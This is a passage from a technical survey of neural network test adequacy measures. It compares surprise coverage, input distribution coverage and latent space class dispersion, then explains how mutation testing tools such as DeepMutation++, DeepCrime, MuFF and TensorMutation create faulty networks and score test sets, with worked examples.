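Most coverage criteria for neural networks depend on such settings. In Guo and colleagues' table of criteria for standard feedforward networks, only boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and Neural Coverage have no settings. Neural Coverage can still decrease when a tester adds inputs, so a criterion without settings is not necessarily sound.

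### What adversarial images did to coverage in 2018

Kim and colleagues tested whether surprise coverage rises as a test set becomes more varied. They started with the 10,000 original test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and added 1,000 adversarial images at a time, using a different attack at each step. Besides the fast gradient sign method and Carlini-Wagner, they used two versions of a repeated-step attack and a saliency attack, which changes the pixels that most affect the prediction. The table gives coverage in percent after each step:

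| Test set | MNIST, LSC | MNIST, DSC | CIFAR-10, LSC | CIFAR-10, DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 29.5 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 66.2 |
| + fast gradient sign | 34.9 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 70.1 |
| + repeated-step, version A | 37.1 | 65.0 | 55.8 | 70.6 |
| + repeated-step, version B | 56.3 | 67.2 | 57.7 | 80.9 |
| + saliency | 61.9 | 70.9 | 61.1 | 83.4 |
| + Carlini-Wagner | 62.0 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 84.1 |

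Kim and colleagues compared surprise coverage with the older criteria because they were concerned that, if the two did not rise together, surprise coverage might be measuring something other than variety. Most of the older criteria did rise with it. On MNIST, for example, boundary coverage rose from 6.52 to 43.48 percent, although plain neuron coverage barely changed. But this agreement is weak support for surprise coverage, because the older criteria later did poorly as guides to errors.

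The experiment doesn't show that surprise coverage finds faults on natural data. As in the early tests of neuron coverage, no comparison set grew by the same number of natural images. Adversarial images also tend to produce unusual activation traces, so they are likely to land in intervals that natural images leave empty. But a network can misclassify a natural image without producing an unusual trace. If it mistakes a badly written 4 for an ordinary 9, the image will have a low surprise score and fall in an interval that many correctly classified nines already cover. Adding it to the test set would reveal an error without raising coverage.

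Even among the adversarial images, coverage did not follow errors closely. The MNIST network correctly classified only 9 to 19 percent of the images from each of the five attacks. Version B of the repeated-step attack raised LSC by 19.2 percentage points, while Carlini-Wagner raised it by 0.1, which is one interval out of 1,000. Attacks added later had fewer empty intervals to fill, but 381 were still empty before the Carlini-Wagner images were added. Kim and colleagues had computed LSC from the last hidden layer, where the Carlini-Wagner images were less surprising than ordinary ones.

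The results for one of the steering networks are more encouraging. Adding 700 road images with a single black rectangle covering part of the scene raised LSC from 30 to 42 percent. Another 700 images with several rectangles left it unchanged, and 700 with altered lighting then raised it to 76 percent. Surprise coverage thus rose substantially with a new kind of change but not with more of a similar kind. This makes it useful for measuring variety, whether or not the new images reveal errors.

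### Credit for invalid inputs

The simplest way to fill the upper intervals is to add inputs unrelated to the network's task. The upper bound excludes the most extreme of these inputs, but images of random noise may well score below it.

*DeepXplore* and similar tools generate test inputs, some of which are not valid for the network. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports a case where valid tests reached a coverage of 0.692 and adding invalid tests raised it to 0.808. That study used neuron coverage and its refinements. Surprise coverage seems at least as vulnerable to this problem, because surprise scores directly measure how much an input differs from the training data.

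### Input distribution coverage, step by step

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, proposed a measure that gives no credit for such inputs. It is a black-box measure, meaning that the tester doesn't need to look inside the network or even run it. The calculation has five steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on the training inputs. This is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses each input into a short list of numbers, called latent features, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from them. Training also pushes the values of each feature towards a standard normal distribution.
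2. Remove out-of-distribution test inputs. The main filter in the paper trains the encoder a little further on the one input in question. If the autoencoder then fits that input much better than before, the input was unfamiliar and the filter rejects it.
3. Encode the remaining inputs and ignore any latent features that hardly vary. One autoencoder for CIFAR-10 had 32 features, of which only 11 carried useful information.
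4. Divide the range of each feature into partitions of equal probability. With four partitions, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
5. Choose a number t, and count how many combinations of partitions the test inputs contain across every group of t features. Divide by the number of possible combinations.

With k features and p partitions each, the number of combinations of partitions across t features is the number of ways to choose t features out of k, multiplied by pᵗ. Dola and colleagues leave out combinations that are extremely improbable under the normal distribution, such as very large values on many features at once, and ignore test inputs in those regions.

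Suppose the autoencoder for a set of handwritten digits has learned three features: size, slant and thickness. Each has two partitions, low and high, and the tester chooses pairwise combinations, so t = 2. The three pairs of features have four combinations each, for a total of 12. A digit that is low on all three features covers three of the 12: low size with low slant, low size with low thickness, and low slant with low thickness.

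| Test set (size, slant, thickness) | Combinations covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs, all LLL | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| LLL, HHH | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| LLL, LHH, HLH, HHL | 12 of 12 | 100% |

The set with LLL and HHH includes both partitions of every feature, so it would score 100 percent if the tester counted each feature separately. Pairwise counting shows that it has no large, thin digits. The last set covers every pair with four of the eight possible kinds of digit, so it would score 50 percent if the tester counted all three features together.

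The number of inputs also limits input distribution coverage. Each input contains one combination for each group of t features, so m inputs can cover at most m/pᵗ of the combinations when all of them are possible. In most of their experiments, Dola and colleagues used 20 partitions and groups of three features, which gives 8,000 combinations per group. A set of 100 inputs could therefore score at most 1.25 percent. They chose these settings so that the standard test sets would leave at least a fifth of the combinations uncovered, leaving room to measure the effect of adding tests.

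An earlier proposal, *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), also partitioned the latent features of a variational autoencoder, but its main definition required covering every combination of partitions across all the features. Dola and colleagues estimated around 10⁸¹ such combinations for several datasets. For an autoencoder with 63 useful features and 20 partitions per feature, taking the features three at a time reduces this to about 318 million combinations, and each input covers 39,711 of them.

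Another advantage is that a low score comes with a list of missing combinations, which the decoder can turn into new test inputs. Dola and colleagues demonstrate this on dSprites, a set of artificial images of simple shapes. They started with four images, and the filter rejected one that was entirely black. The other three covered 11 of 20 individual partitions, or 55 percent. Two new images from the decoder covered the remaining nine. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, developed this idea into a test generator that can also target rare inputs. According to Dola's doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, the tests it generates reach 100 percent adequacy. Surprise coverage gives a tester less information, because an empty interval shows how surprising the missing input should be but not what it should look like.

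### What its designers found

The strongest evidence that the measure responds to variety comes from dSprites, a dataset in which the true features of every image are known. Dola and colleagues compared adding images that had a new feature value with adding about nine times as many that did not. The smaller addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. In one case, a set with two of the six shape sizes had a median coverage of 60.64 percent. Adding about 12,300 images with a third size raised it to 70.93 percent, while adding 221,212 images with the original two sizes raised it only to 63.16 percent.

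The pattern did not hold for rotation. Dola and colleagues attribute this to symmetry. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so new rotation values often produced no new images. In those cases, it was arguably correct that the measure did not increase.

Their evidence linking coverage to errors is much weaker. They report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of mispredicted inputs in a test set. But they built each series of test sets by starting with the inputs in one partition of a feature and adding those in the next partition at each step, so neither coverage nor the number of mispredictions could fall. Any two quantities that only rise have a rank correlation close to 1. The number of correctly classified images would also have correlated strongly with coverage. A fairer comparison would use separately drawn sets of equal size.

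They also compared input distribution coverage with older criteria by adding 1,000 images at a time from several kinds of automatic test generator, after removing the out-of-distribution ones. It rose by at least 1 percent in 20 of 25 cases, compared with 17 for DSC and 6 for strong activation coverage. Overall, it was significantly more sensitive than LSC, but not more sensitive than DSC. These results don't show whether the added images revealed anything wrong with the network.

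In another experiment they compared it with mutation testing, using DeepCrime, a tool that makes mutants by retraining a network with deliberate mistakes in its data or code. They split the test images of MNIST by slant, and those of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories, by type of item:

| Test set | Mutation score (%) | Input distribution coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
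| MNIST, left-slanting digits | 100 | 36.34 |
| MNIST, right-slanting digits | 93.33 | 32.81 |
| MNIST, all | 100 | 59.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST, footwear and bags | 91.93 | 25.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 80.64 | 36.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, all | 100 | 56.95 |

The left-slanting digits killed every mutant, so the mutation score did not show that half the range of slants was missing. Input distribution coverage was much lower for the partial sets, but some of that drop must come from their smaller size. A random set of the same size would have shown how much. The two measures also rank the parts of Fashion-MNIST differently as test sets.

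### The autoencoder and the filter

The coverage score depends on the autoencoder as well as the test set. Dola and colleagues trained four autoencoders for Fashion-MNIST, which retained 4, 4, 8 and 15 useful features. When they scored the same randomly chosen test sets with each autoencoder, the type that retained the most features gave significantly higher coverage. They recommend choosing an autoencoder whose latent values closely follow the normal distribution. This is reasonable guidance, but testers still need to know which autoencoder was used to interpret a coverage of, say, 60 percent.

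The filter accounts for nearly all the running time. For 10,000 MNIST images, it took 8,216 seconds, or over two hours, while the other main steps together took about 5 seconds with the faster autoencoder. A quicker filter reduced the total time for CIFAR-10 from 11,047 to 893 seconds. However, filters can differ in how many images they accept. Of 2,000 generated CIFAR-10 images, one filter accepted 1,628, another 1,686 and a third 1,845.

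Filtering also creates a problem that surprise coverage doesn't have. The filter can reject inputs that differ from the training data even if they could occur in use. If a driving network's training data contain no night scenes, the filter may reject night scenes from the test set as invalid, so the inputs most likely to expose the gap would not count toward coverage. Night scenes would probably increase surprise coverage, but random noise might too. Distinguishing between them with either measure requires other information about the conditions in which the network will operate.

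### A score that ignores the network

The main objection to input distribution coverage is that it does not depend on the model under test. Once a tester has trained the autoencoder, a given test set gets the same score for every network trained on those data. In Dola and colleagues' experiments, the MNIST test sets had the same coverage for three networks whose accuracy ranged from 97.88 to 98.53 percent. The score would also have been the same for a network trained on those images with half the labels wrong, because the autoencoder does not use the labels.

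A test set that tests one network well may miss the weaknesses of another. A measure that does not depend on the network cannot detect this. It also cannot show that a network handles two kinds of input differently if the autoencoder puts them in the same partition.

Dola and colleagues see black-box measures as a complement to those that examine the network. Conventional software testing similarly distinguishes covering the range of possible inputs from covering the code. Because black-box measures don't depend on the network, a company that retrains its network every week on the same data could keep using the same autoencoder and coverage scores. For the same reason, it would be odd to use the score alone to decide whether a particular network is ready for release.

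### Latent Space Class Dispersion

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, returned to the network's internal values with a simpler measure, LSCD. For each class, it takes the average activation trace of the training inputs as the centre, then finds the mean distance of the test inputs from the centre of their true class:

LSCD of a class = mean distance from its test inputs to its training centre

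LSCD = mean of these values over all classes

If class A has two test inputs at distances 1 and 3 from its centre, and class B has one at distance 4, the class values are 2 and 4 and the LSCD is 3. LSCD doesn't require choosing intervals or bounds. But it is an average, so adding tests can lower it. Another class A input at a distance of 0.5 would reduce the score to 2.75. LSCD also has no maximum, and its scale varies between networks. The original test sets scored 25.27 for MNIST, 6.14 for SVHN and 55.71 for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

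Vekariya and colleagues point out that earlier work on surprise coverage relied on adversarial images. They instead generated "corner cases" by applying changes such as fog, blur and contrast to correctly classified images and keeping those the network then misclassified. An automated checker accepted 99.56 percent of these as valid, but it was lenient, because they had set it to wrongly reject only 0.01 percent of ordinary images.

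LSCD was higher for the corner cases than for the original test images on all three datasets. DSC was higher on MNIST and GTSRB, but on SVHN it fell from 0.62 to between 0.49 and 0.53. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that outliers in the training data distorted the distances. The size of the test sets could also explain the drop. The SVHN test set has 26,032 images, but each set of corner cases had only about 14,300 with which to fill the 1,000 intervals. On MNIST and GTSRB, where DSC rose, the sets of corner cases were larger than the original test sets.

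The rise in LSCD is less informative than it looks. Misclassified images usually lie far from the centre of their true class, so a set of them tends to have a high LSCD almost by definition.

Their main experiment compared the measures with mutation scores. They trained 129 mutants with faults such as wrong labels, unsuitable learning rates and missing training data. For each mutant, they calculated DSC, LSCD and accuracy, along with a mutation score equal to the share of test inputs on which the mutant and the original network disagreed. The table gives the correlation of each measure with that score:

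| Dataset | Mutants | DSC | LSCD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 0.574 | 0.771 | −0.942 |
| SVHN | 42 | 0.020 | 0.878 | −0.929 |
| GTSRB | 47 | 0.159 | 0.975 | −0.992 |
| Average | | 0.251 | 0.874 | −0.954 |

Vekariya and colleagues conclude that LSCD could be a substitute for mutation testing that takes less computation, and that DSC is a poor substitute. The experiment doesn't support either conclusion very well, because the correlations are calculated across mutants. They show which measure changes most consistently as the network becomes more damaged, but a tester comparing test sets needs to know whether, for a fixed network and a fixed group of mutants, the sets with higher DSC or LSCD also kill more mutants. DSC could predict this well despite its average correlation of 0.251 here, and LSCD could turn out to be a poor predictor.

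Accuracy had the strongest correlation on every dataset, almost as a matter of arithmetic. The original GTSRB network correctly classified 99.71 percent of the original test images, so a mutant that disagreed with it on one of them was nearly always wrong. This made the mutation score on those images almost the same as the mutant's error rate.

LSCD is faster to compute. With the activation traces already stored, it took 2 minutes 45 seconds for all 129 mutants, compared with about 100 minutes for a multi-threaded version of DSC. But unlike DSC, it requires the true label of every test input, and the effort of labelling thousands of images by hand could easily outweigh the computing time saved. A tester who has the labels can also calculate accuracy with almost no extra computation.

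## How mutant networks are made

Mutation testing requires networks with deliberately introduced faults, such as the 129 that Vekariya and colleagues used to evaluate their coverage measure. Testers make pre-training mutants by corrupting the training data or code and retraining the network. They make post-training mutants by changing the trained network directly, which takes seconds.

In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed eight operators that apply before training and eight that apply to the trained network. Some of the pre-training operators duplicate, mislabel, delete, reorder or add noise to part of the training data. Others add or remove a layer, or remove activation functions. Ma and colleagues wanted mutants that a good test set would detect more often than a poor one, and did not intend them to imitate human mistakes. Weijun Shen and colleagues published MuNN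 in the same year, with five operators, including one that deletes neurons from a trained network.

To check this, they compared test sets drawn evenly from all classes with sets of the same size drawn mostly from one class. The evenly drawn sets produced a higher average error rate on the mutants in all 12 comparisons. But with post-training mutants the difference was often small, such as 4.55 versus 4.30 percent.

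### Damaging a trained network

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMutation++*, developed the post-training route into a tool that later studies have often used for comparison. It has nine operators for recurrent networks, which process sequences, and these eight for ordinary feedforward networks:

| Operator | Change to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Weight noise | Multiplies some weights by random factors, mostly close to 1 |
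| Weight shuffling | Reorders the weights on a neuron's incoming connections |
| Neuron blocking | Stops a neuron from affecting later layers |
| Activation inversion | Reverses the sign of a neuron's value before its activation function |
| Neuron switching | Exchanges two neurons in the same layer |
| Layer removal | Removes a randomly chosen layer |
| Layer addition | Inserts an extra activation layer |
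| Layer duplication | Adds a copy of an existing layer |

For the first five, the user sets the share of weights or neurons to change.

Suppose a layer has two neurons that both receive inputs x₁ and x₂. The first neuron has weights 1 and −0.5, and the second has weights 0.5 and 0.5. Both use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. The network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's, then classifies the input as A if the result is positive and B otherwise.

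On the input (3, 1), the neurons produce 2.5 and 2, so the result is 0.5 and the answer is A. Activation inversion on the first neuron turns its 2.5 into −2.5, which ReLU replaces with 0. The result is then −2, and the mutant answers B. The table shows the results for three inputs, with each of the first four operators acting on the first neuron:

| Network | Input (3, 1) | Input (5, 0) | Input (1, 3) |
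|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, A | 2.5, A | −2, B |
| Weight noise (1 becomes 0.8) | −0.1, B | 1.5, A | −2, B |
| Weight shuffling | −2, B | −2.5, B | 0.5, A |
| Neuron blocking | −2, B | −2.5, B | −2, B |
| Activation inversion | −2, B | −2.5, B | −1.5, B |
| Neuron switching | −0.5, B | −2.5, B | 2, A |

The input (5, 0) is a clear case of A, but it kills every mutant except the one with weight noise, which only (3, 1), an input near the class boundary, kills. A test set of clear cases can therefore score as well on the four cruder mutants as one that includes a borderline case. Ma and colleagues likewise expected inputs near the boundary to kill more mutants.

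The same operator can also produce very different mutants from the same network. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) tried the operators on four networks, which recognised digits, identified speakers, estimated gaze direction and predicted steering angles. When they applied activation inversion twice to the same digit network, the two mutants differed in accuracy by 44 percentage points because the operator had picked different neurons. A test set's score could therefore depend heavily on which mutants the tool happened to generate.

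The three layer operators did worst. None of them produced a mutant that was both stable and possible to kill on any of the networks. Layer removal works only on a layer whose input and output have the same shape, and in these networks only dropout layers qualified. Dropout switches off random neurons during training but does nothing afterwards, so removing it left the predictions unchanged. Layer addition was far more disruptive. For 99.88 percent of the training images, some of the 20 such mutants of one digit network were right and others were wrong.

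Weight noise is the mildest operator, but it has flaws too. Ma and colleagues defined it as a small random shift, whereas DeepMutation++ multiplies the weight by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise, and then clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. If ε is below −1, the weight changes sign, which can have a large effect. Clipping would also reduce a weight of 2 to 1, even if the noise had barely altered it.

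### Mistakes taken from real projects

In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) wanted mutants that imitate developers' real mistakes. They started from three published studies of faults in deep learning software. The largest had classified 92 types of fault using interviews with developers, questions on Stack Overflow and reports on GitHub.

Two of the researchers went through the evidence behind each fault and wrote an operator that would reproduce it. They left out faults that crash the program, since any test would reveal those. They proposed operators separately for 49 fault labels, agreed on 42, and settled the other seven in a meeting. The first study yielded 27 operators, and the other two studies added five and three, for a total of 35.

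DeepCrime, the resulting tool, includes 24 of them:

| Target | Operators |
|---|---|
| Training data (5) | Change labels; remove data; make the classes less balanced; add noise; give near-identical inputs different labels |
| Training settings (4) | Change the batch size; stop using batches; lower the learning rate; change the number of passes through the data |
| Activation functions (3) | Add, change or remove one |
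| Regularisation, which limits overfitting (5) | Add, change or remove a penalty on large weights; change the dropout rate; change how long training continues without improvement |
| Weights (3) | Change their starting values; add or remove a layer's bias terms |
| Loss function (1) | Replace the measure of error that training minimises |
| Optimisation (2) | Replace the training algorithm; change the limit on the size of its updates |
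| Validation (1) | Remove the data used to check progress during training |

Ten of the 11 missing operators change the network's layers, for example by altering their size or type. Humbatova and colleagues left these out because changing one layer often forces changes in others and can crash the program. DeepCrime therefore can't imitate some common design mistakes.

Most operators also need a setting, such as how much training data to remove. DeepCrime can search for a setting that makes the mutant killable but not trivial, meaning that the training data reveal the damage but not on nearly every input. For continuous settings, it tries the most extreme value first. If the training data kill that mutant, it tries the middle of the range, then searches the lower half if the new mutant is killed and the upper half if it survives.

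Suppose the training data can kill any mutant trained without at least 20 percent of the data. The search over 0 to 99 percent would go as follows:

| Data removed | Killed? | Range still to search |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Yes | 0 to 99% |
| 49.5% | Yes | 0 to 49.5% |
| 24.8% | Yes | 0 to 24.8% |
| 12.4% | No | 12.4 to 24.8% |
| 18.6% | No | 18.6 to 24.8% |
| 21.7% | Yes | 18.6 to 21.7% |

The search would stop there because the remaining range is narrower than 5 percentage points, the precision Humbatova and colleagues used. DeepCrime trains 20 copies for each setting to account for random variation between training runs. This search would therefore take 120 training runs, plus 20 for the original network.

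When a setting has a list of options, such as the available loss functions, DeepCrime tries all of them. For batch size, where a larger value does not always do more damage, the user supplies the values to try.

The search determines how severe each mistake is, so only the type of mistake comes from real projects. For example, the amount of data removed is close to the smallest amount detectable with the training data, whereas a developer might accidentally lose half the dataset. A barely detectable mutant is useful for finding gaps in a test set, but it may be much milder than the fault it imitates.

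### Equivalent, trivial and redundant mutants

Equivalent mutants, which no test set can kill, and trivial mutants, which almost any test set can kill, bring the scores of different test sets closer together. Suppose that, of ten mutants, two are equivalent to the original network, five are trivial and three are informative. A weak test set that kills the trivial mutants and one informative mutant scores 60 percent, while a strong set that kills the trivial mutants and all three informative ones scores 80 percent. Removing the equivalent and trivial mutants changes the scores to 33 and 100 percent.

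Researchers usually can't prove that a mutant is equivalent to the original network, so they use approximate rules. DeepCrime treats a mutant as probably equivalent if the training data do not kill it. The reasoning is that networks are most accurate on their training data, so even slight damage should show there. But a mutant that behaves differently only on unfamiliar inputs, such as night scenes missing from the training data, could also survive. The rule would then exclude a mutant that could have revealed a gap in the tests.

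Humbatova and colleagues call a mutant trivial if, averaged over the repeated trainings, at least 90 percent of the training inputs are ones that the original gets right and the mutant gets wrong. This rule is very lenient. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a useless mutant that always gives the same answer still gets 10 percent of the inputs right and fails on the other 90 percent. If the original makes any mistakes on the other nine classes, the share falls below 90 percent and the mutant does not count as trivial.

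Ma and colleagues limited lost accuracy by discarding any mutant that was wrong on more than 20 percent of the test inputs that the original got right. They measured this on the test set under evaluation, which can work against a strong test set. If a mutant fails on 15 percent of one set and 25 percent of another, the filter keeps it for the first set but removes it for the second, even though the second is better at exposing it. A separate, fixed set of inputs for the filter would avoid this.

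DeepMutation++ lets users choose the accuracy limit. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) kept only mutants with at least 90 percent of the original network's accuracy. If the original has 97 percent accuracy, the cutoff is 87.3 percent. A mutant at the cutoff would make about 97 more errors than the original on 1,000 typical test images, so almost any reasonable test set would expose it. A mutant that lost only 0.1 percentage points would make about one more error, and many test sets could miss it.

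A stricter limit would remove more of the obvious mutants, but it could leave only equivalent ones, or none at all. Kim and colleagues say this is why users find the DeepMutation++ threshold hard to set by hand. In *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026) report that when they altered more than 5 percent of the neurons with the original DeepMutation tool, its filter rejected so many mutants that the program ran for days without producing any.

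Redundant mutants are a different problem because they inflate the score and waste computing time. Suppose only two images kill mutant M₁, while those two and 30 others kill mutant M₂. Any test set that kills M₁ also kills M₂, so M₂ adds nothing if M₁ is present.

When a mutant is made by retraining, an image may kill it in some training runs but not in others. DeepCrime therefore uses 20 pairs of original and mutant networks to estimate the probability that each image kills the mutant, and compares two mutants only on images where the estimates clearly differ. For example, if an image kills one mutant in 14 of 20 pairs and another in 6, the 90 percent confidence intervals that Humbatova and colleagues use do not overlap, so the comparison includes that image. If the counts are 14 and 8, the intervals overlap and the comparison ignores the image.

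### The cost of retraining

Mutation analysis takes much longer with pre-training mutants. Ahmed and colleagues cite a test by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, who ran both kinds of mutation analysis on LeNet-5, a small image network, with MNIST. The analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, which is more than 150 times as long.

The difference can be larger for networks that take longer to train. Kim and colleagues measured the average number of seconds needed to generate one mutant with each tool, including their own, MuFF:

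| Network's task | DeepMutation++ | MuFF | DeepCrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 13 | 204 | 1,212 |
| Speaker identification | 19 | 255 | 18,549 |
| Gaze direction | 14 | 170 | 22,445 |
| Steering angle | 44 | 726 | 39,976 |

DeepCrime took about 93 times as long as DeepMutation++ on MNIST and about 1,600 times as long for gaze direction. It averaged 5.7 hours per mutant across the four networks. Part of the gap arises because DeepCrime trains each mutant 20 times to guard against random variation, a safeguard that DeepMutation++ lacks.

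MuFF adds a similar safeguard to the post-training route. It applies an operator to 20 separately trained originals and calculates how precisely the resulting mutants determine the average accuracy. With n mutants, it uses the relative standard error:

relative standard error = standard deviation of accuracy / (√n × mean accuracy)

If the standard error of the mutants' mean accuracy exceeds 5 percent of that mean, MuFF generates 20 more mutants, up to a total of 100. For example, with a mean accuracy of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 20 points, the error is 7.5 percent for 20 mutants, 5.3 percent for 40 and 4.3 percent for 60, so MuFF would stop at 60. If the error is still above 5 percent with 100 mutants, MuFF tries a milder change.

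MuFF also replaces the cruder operators with two inhibitors. The weight inhibitor multiplies randomly chosen weights by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1, and the neuron inhibitor does the same to the outgoing weights of chosen neurons. With λ at 0.2, a weight of 1 becomes 0.8. This is the same change as in the weight-noise example, where only the borderline input exposed it. With λ at 1, the weight becomes zero, so an inhibitor never flips a weight's sign. MuFF searches for a value of λ just large enough for the training data to kill the mutant.

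MuFF's sensitivity, the relative change in mutation score between a weak test set and a strong one, was on average 60 percentage points higher than DeepMutation++'s and 25 points higher than DeepCrime's. Kim and colleagues had also given the DeepMutation++ operators the same search and stability check as MuFF's, so a lack of these can't explain DeepMutation++'s lower sensitivity. The sensitivity of its weight noise operator was 96.78 percent on MNIST, close to the 100 percent of both inhibitors, but only 1.27 percent on the gaze network.

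MuFF was 61 times faster than DeepCrime on average and 15 times slower than DeepMutation++. Its mutants had different patterns of neuron activation from DeepCrime's, so it does not reproduce DeepCrime's mutants, but it may still be a faster way to compare test sets.

### Testing the mutants faster

Even when mutants are quick to make, running thousands of inputs through hundreds of them takes time. In *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) tried two shortcuts on eight small networks. Neuron clustering groups the neurons in a layer that have similar weights and mutates each group at once, which produces fewer mutants. Mutant clustering makes all the mutants, groups those with similar weights and locations, and tests one from each group, on the assumption that the rest would give the same result.

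Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues built Mure, a tool that saves time without changing the score. The layers before a mutant's first altered layer produce exactly the same values as in the original network, so Mure computes those values once for each input and reuses them. For example, suppose a network has ten layers that take equally long to run, and 100 mutants are first altered at layer 8. Running every mutant in full takes 1,000 layer computations for each input. Mure runs the first seven layers once and the last three 100 times, for a total of 307.

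They compared Mure with two faster but approximate methods on seven networks. DM# groups mutants that behave similarly and tests one from each group, while boundary sampling tests only the inputs near the original network's decision boundary. The table includes both shortcuts from the earlier study, though its results come from different networks:

| Method | Average time saved | Average error in mutation score |
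|---|---|---|
| Neuron clustering | 69.77% | −26.84% |
| Mutant clustering | 35.31% | 1.96% |
| Mure | 44.54% | 0% |
| DM# | 63.59% | 3.29% |
| Boundary sampling | 88.97% | 4.99% |

The large error for neuron clustering is expected because altering a group of neurons does more damage than altering one. The minus sign suggests that Lyons and Ghanbari averaged positive and negative errors. If so, some may have cancelled out, and the 1.96 percent for mutant clustering could understate the typical error. For DM# and boundary sampling, the largest errors were 12.88 and 19.13 percent, enough to change which of two similar test sets looks better.

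Mure's savings depend on which layers are altered. They reached 75.57 percent on one image network but were below 18 percent on two text networks. Altering more neurons makes a change to an early layer more likely, which leaves less to reuse. The proof that Mure preserves the score assumes that mutants do not add or remove layers. Ghanbari and colleagues ran their experiments without GPUs and warn that rounding differences on GPUs could slightly change the score.

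Reusing layers cannot help much with DeepCrime's mutants, because retraining usually changes the weights in every layer. Most of the computation for those mutants goes into retraining.

### Predicting the result of retraining

TensorMutation tries to avoid retraining by predicting its effect. It represents a trained network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights on the connections between them. The user requests one of DeepCrime's mutations, such as a lower learning rate. A second network, trained to process such graphs, then predicts how each weight would change, and the tool adds the predicted changes to the original weights.

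To train the predictor, Ahmed and colleagues collected 25,252 pairs of original and mutant networks from 71 programs, using 11 DeepCrime operators, and set aside nine of the programs for testing. They gave both networks in a pair the same random seed so that each neuron in one corresponded to the same neuron in the other. They trained the predictor to match the mutant's outputs and the direction in which its weights had changed.

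The predicted mutants only partly matched the retrained ones. The inputs that killed the two sets had a median overlap of 0.232, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random weight changes of the same size reached 0.126, but TensorMutation did better than them on only five of the nine programs, and the difference was not statistically significant. TensorMutation predicted the direction of the weight changes better than an otherwise identical variant that learned only to match the mutants' outputs, but its median error in the weights was 1.030, slightly worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

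Ahmed and colleagues had found that DeepCrime's mutants resemble real faults more closely than those of DeepMutation++. They then measured the overlap between each tool's mutants and 12 real faults. The median overlap was 0.181 for TensorMutation, 0.130 for DeepCrime, 0.117 for the random changes and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. TensorMutation's advantage was statistically significant only over DeepMutation++. Since random changes of the same size overlapped with real faults nearly as much as DeepCrime's mutants, much of the overlap may reflect the severity of the damage rather than the kind of mistake imitated.

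So far the method works only for fully connected classifiers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Ahmed and colleagues also excluded three networks with more than 6 million connections because training the predictor on them would have taken too much memory and time. Larger networks usually take more computation to retrain, so a working predictor would be most useful for them.

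## When a mutant counts as killed and how scores are computed

Mutation testing needs a rule for deciding when a test set has exposed a mutant, and a formula that turns the results into a score. Researchers use several of each, and the same test set can score 1 under one formula and 0.25 under another.

### Three scores for the same mutants

A tester with post-training mutants can compare each mutant's predictions with those of the original network, one input at a time. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe three formulas based on these comparisons:

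any-input score = (number of mutants that misclassify at least one test input) / (number of mutants)

mutant-class score = (number of mutant-class pairs in which the mutant misclassifies at least one test input of that class) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

average killing score = average, over the test inputs, of the share of mutants whose prediction differs from the original network's

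The any-input and mutant-class scores use only inputs that the original network classifies correctly. The average killing score counts every changed prediction, so it also rises when a mutant corrects one of the original network's errors.

Suppose a test set has four digits, all of which the original network classifies correctly, and there are two mutants:

| Digit | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Share of mutants killed |
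|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 3 | right | wrong | 1/2 |
| 7 | right | wrong | 1/2 |

Both mutants misclassify at least one input, so the any-input score is 1. Mutant 1 fails on two classes and mutant 2 on three, which makes five of 20 possible mutant-class pairs, so the mutant-class score is 0.25. The average killing score is the mean of the last column, 0.75.

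The scores also react differently when the test set changes. Here the tester first uses only one image, the 3 that both mutants get wrong, and later adds an easy 1 that both get right:

| Test set | Any-input | Mutant-class | Average killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| The four digits | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The four digits and an easy 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The any-input score reaches its maximum with a single image, and a large test set will kill almost any mutant, so Ma and colleagues introduced the mutant-class score. This score can't exceed the share of classes that the test set contains, which is 0.3 for these four digits, so it also measures whether the tests cover all the classes.

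The average killing score falls as the tester adds inputs, which an adequacy score should never do. It also tends to be low, because a high score requires most inputs to kill most mutants. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues note that when DeepCrime's developers applied this formula to DeepMutation++ mutants, complete test sets scored only 0.059 to 0.33.

The formulas can disagree about real test sets too. When Ma and colleagues tested post-training mutants of an MNIST network, the test images of 2 killed 83 percent of the mutants and the images of 5 killed 40 percent. But the average mutant misclassified 1.12 percent of the 2s and 2.92 percent of the 5s. The 2s are therefore the better test set by the any-input and mutant-class scores, and the 5s are better by the average killing score.

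### Why one retrained copy is not enough

Comparing predictions one input at a time does not work for pre-training mutants, because two networks trained with the same code and data also differ.

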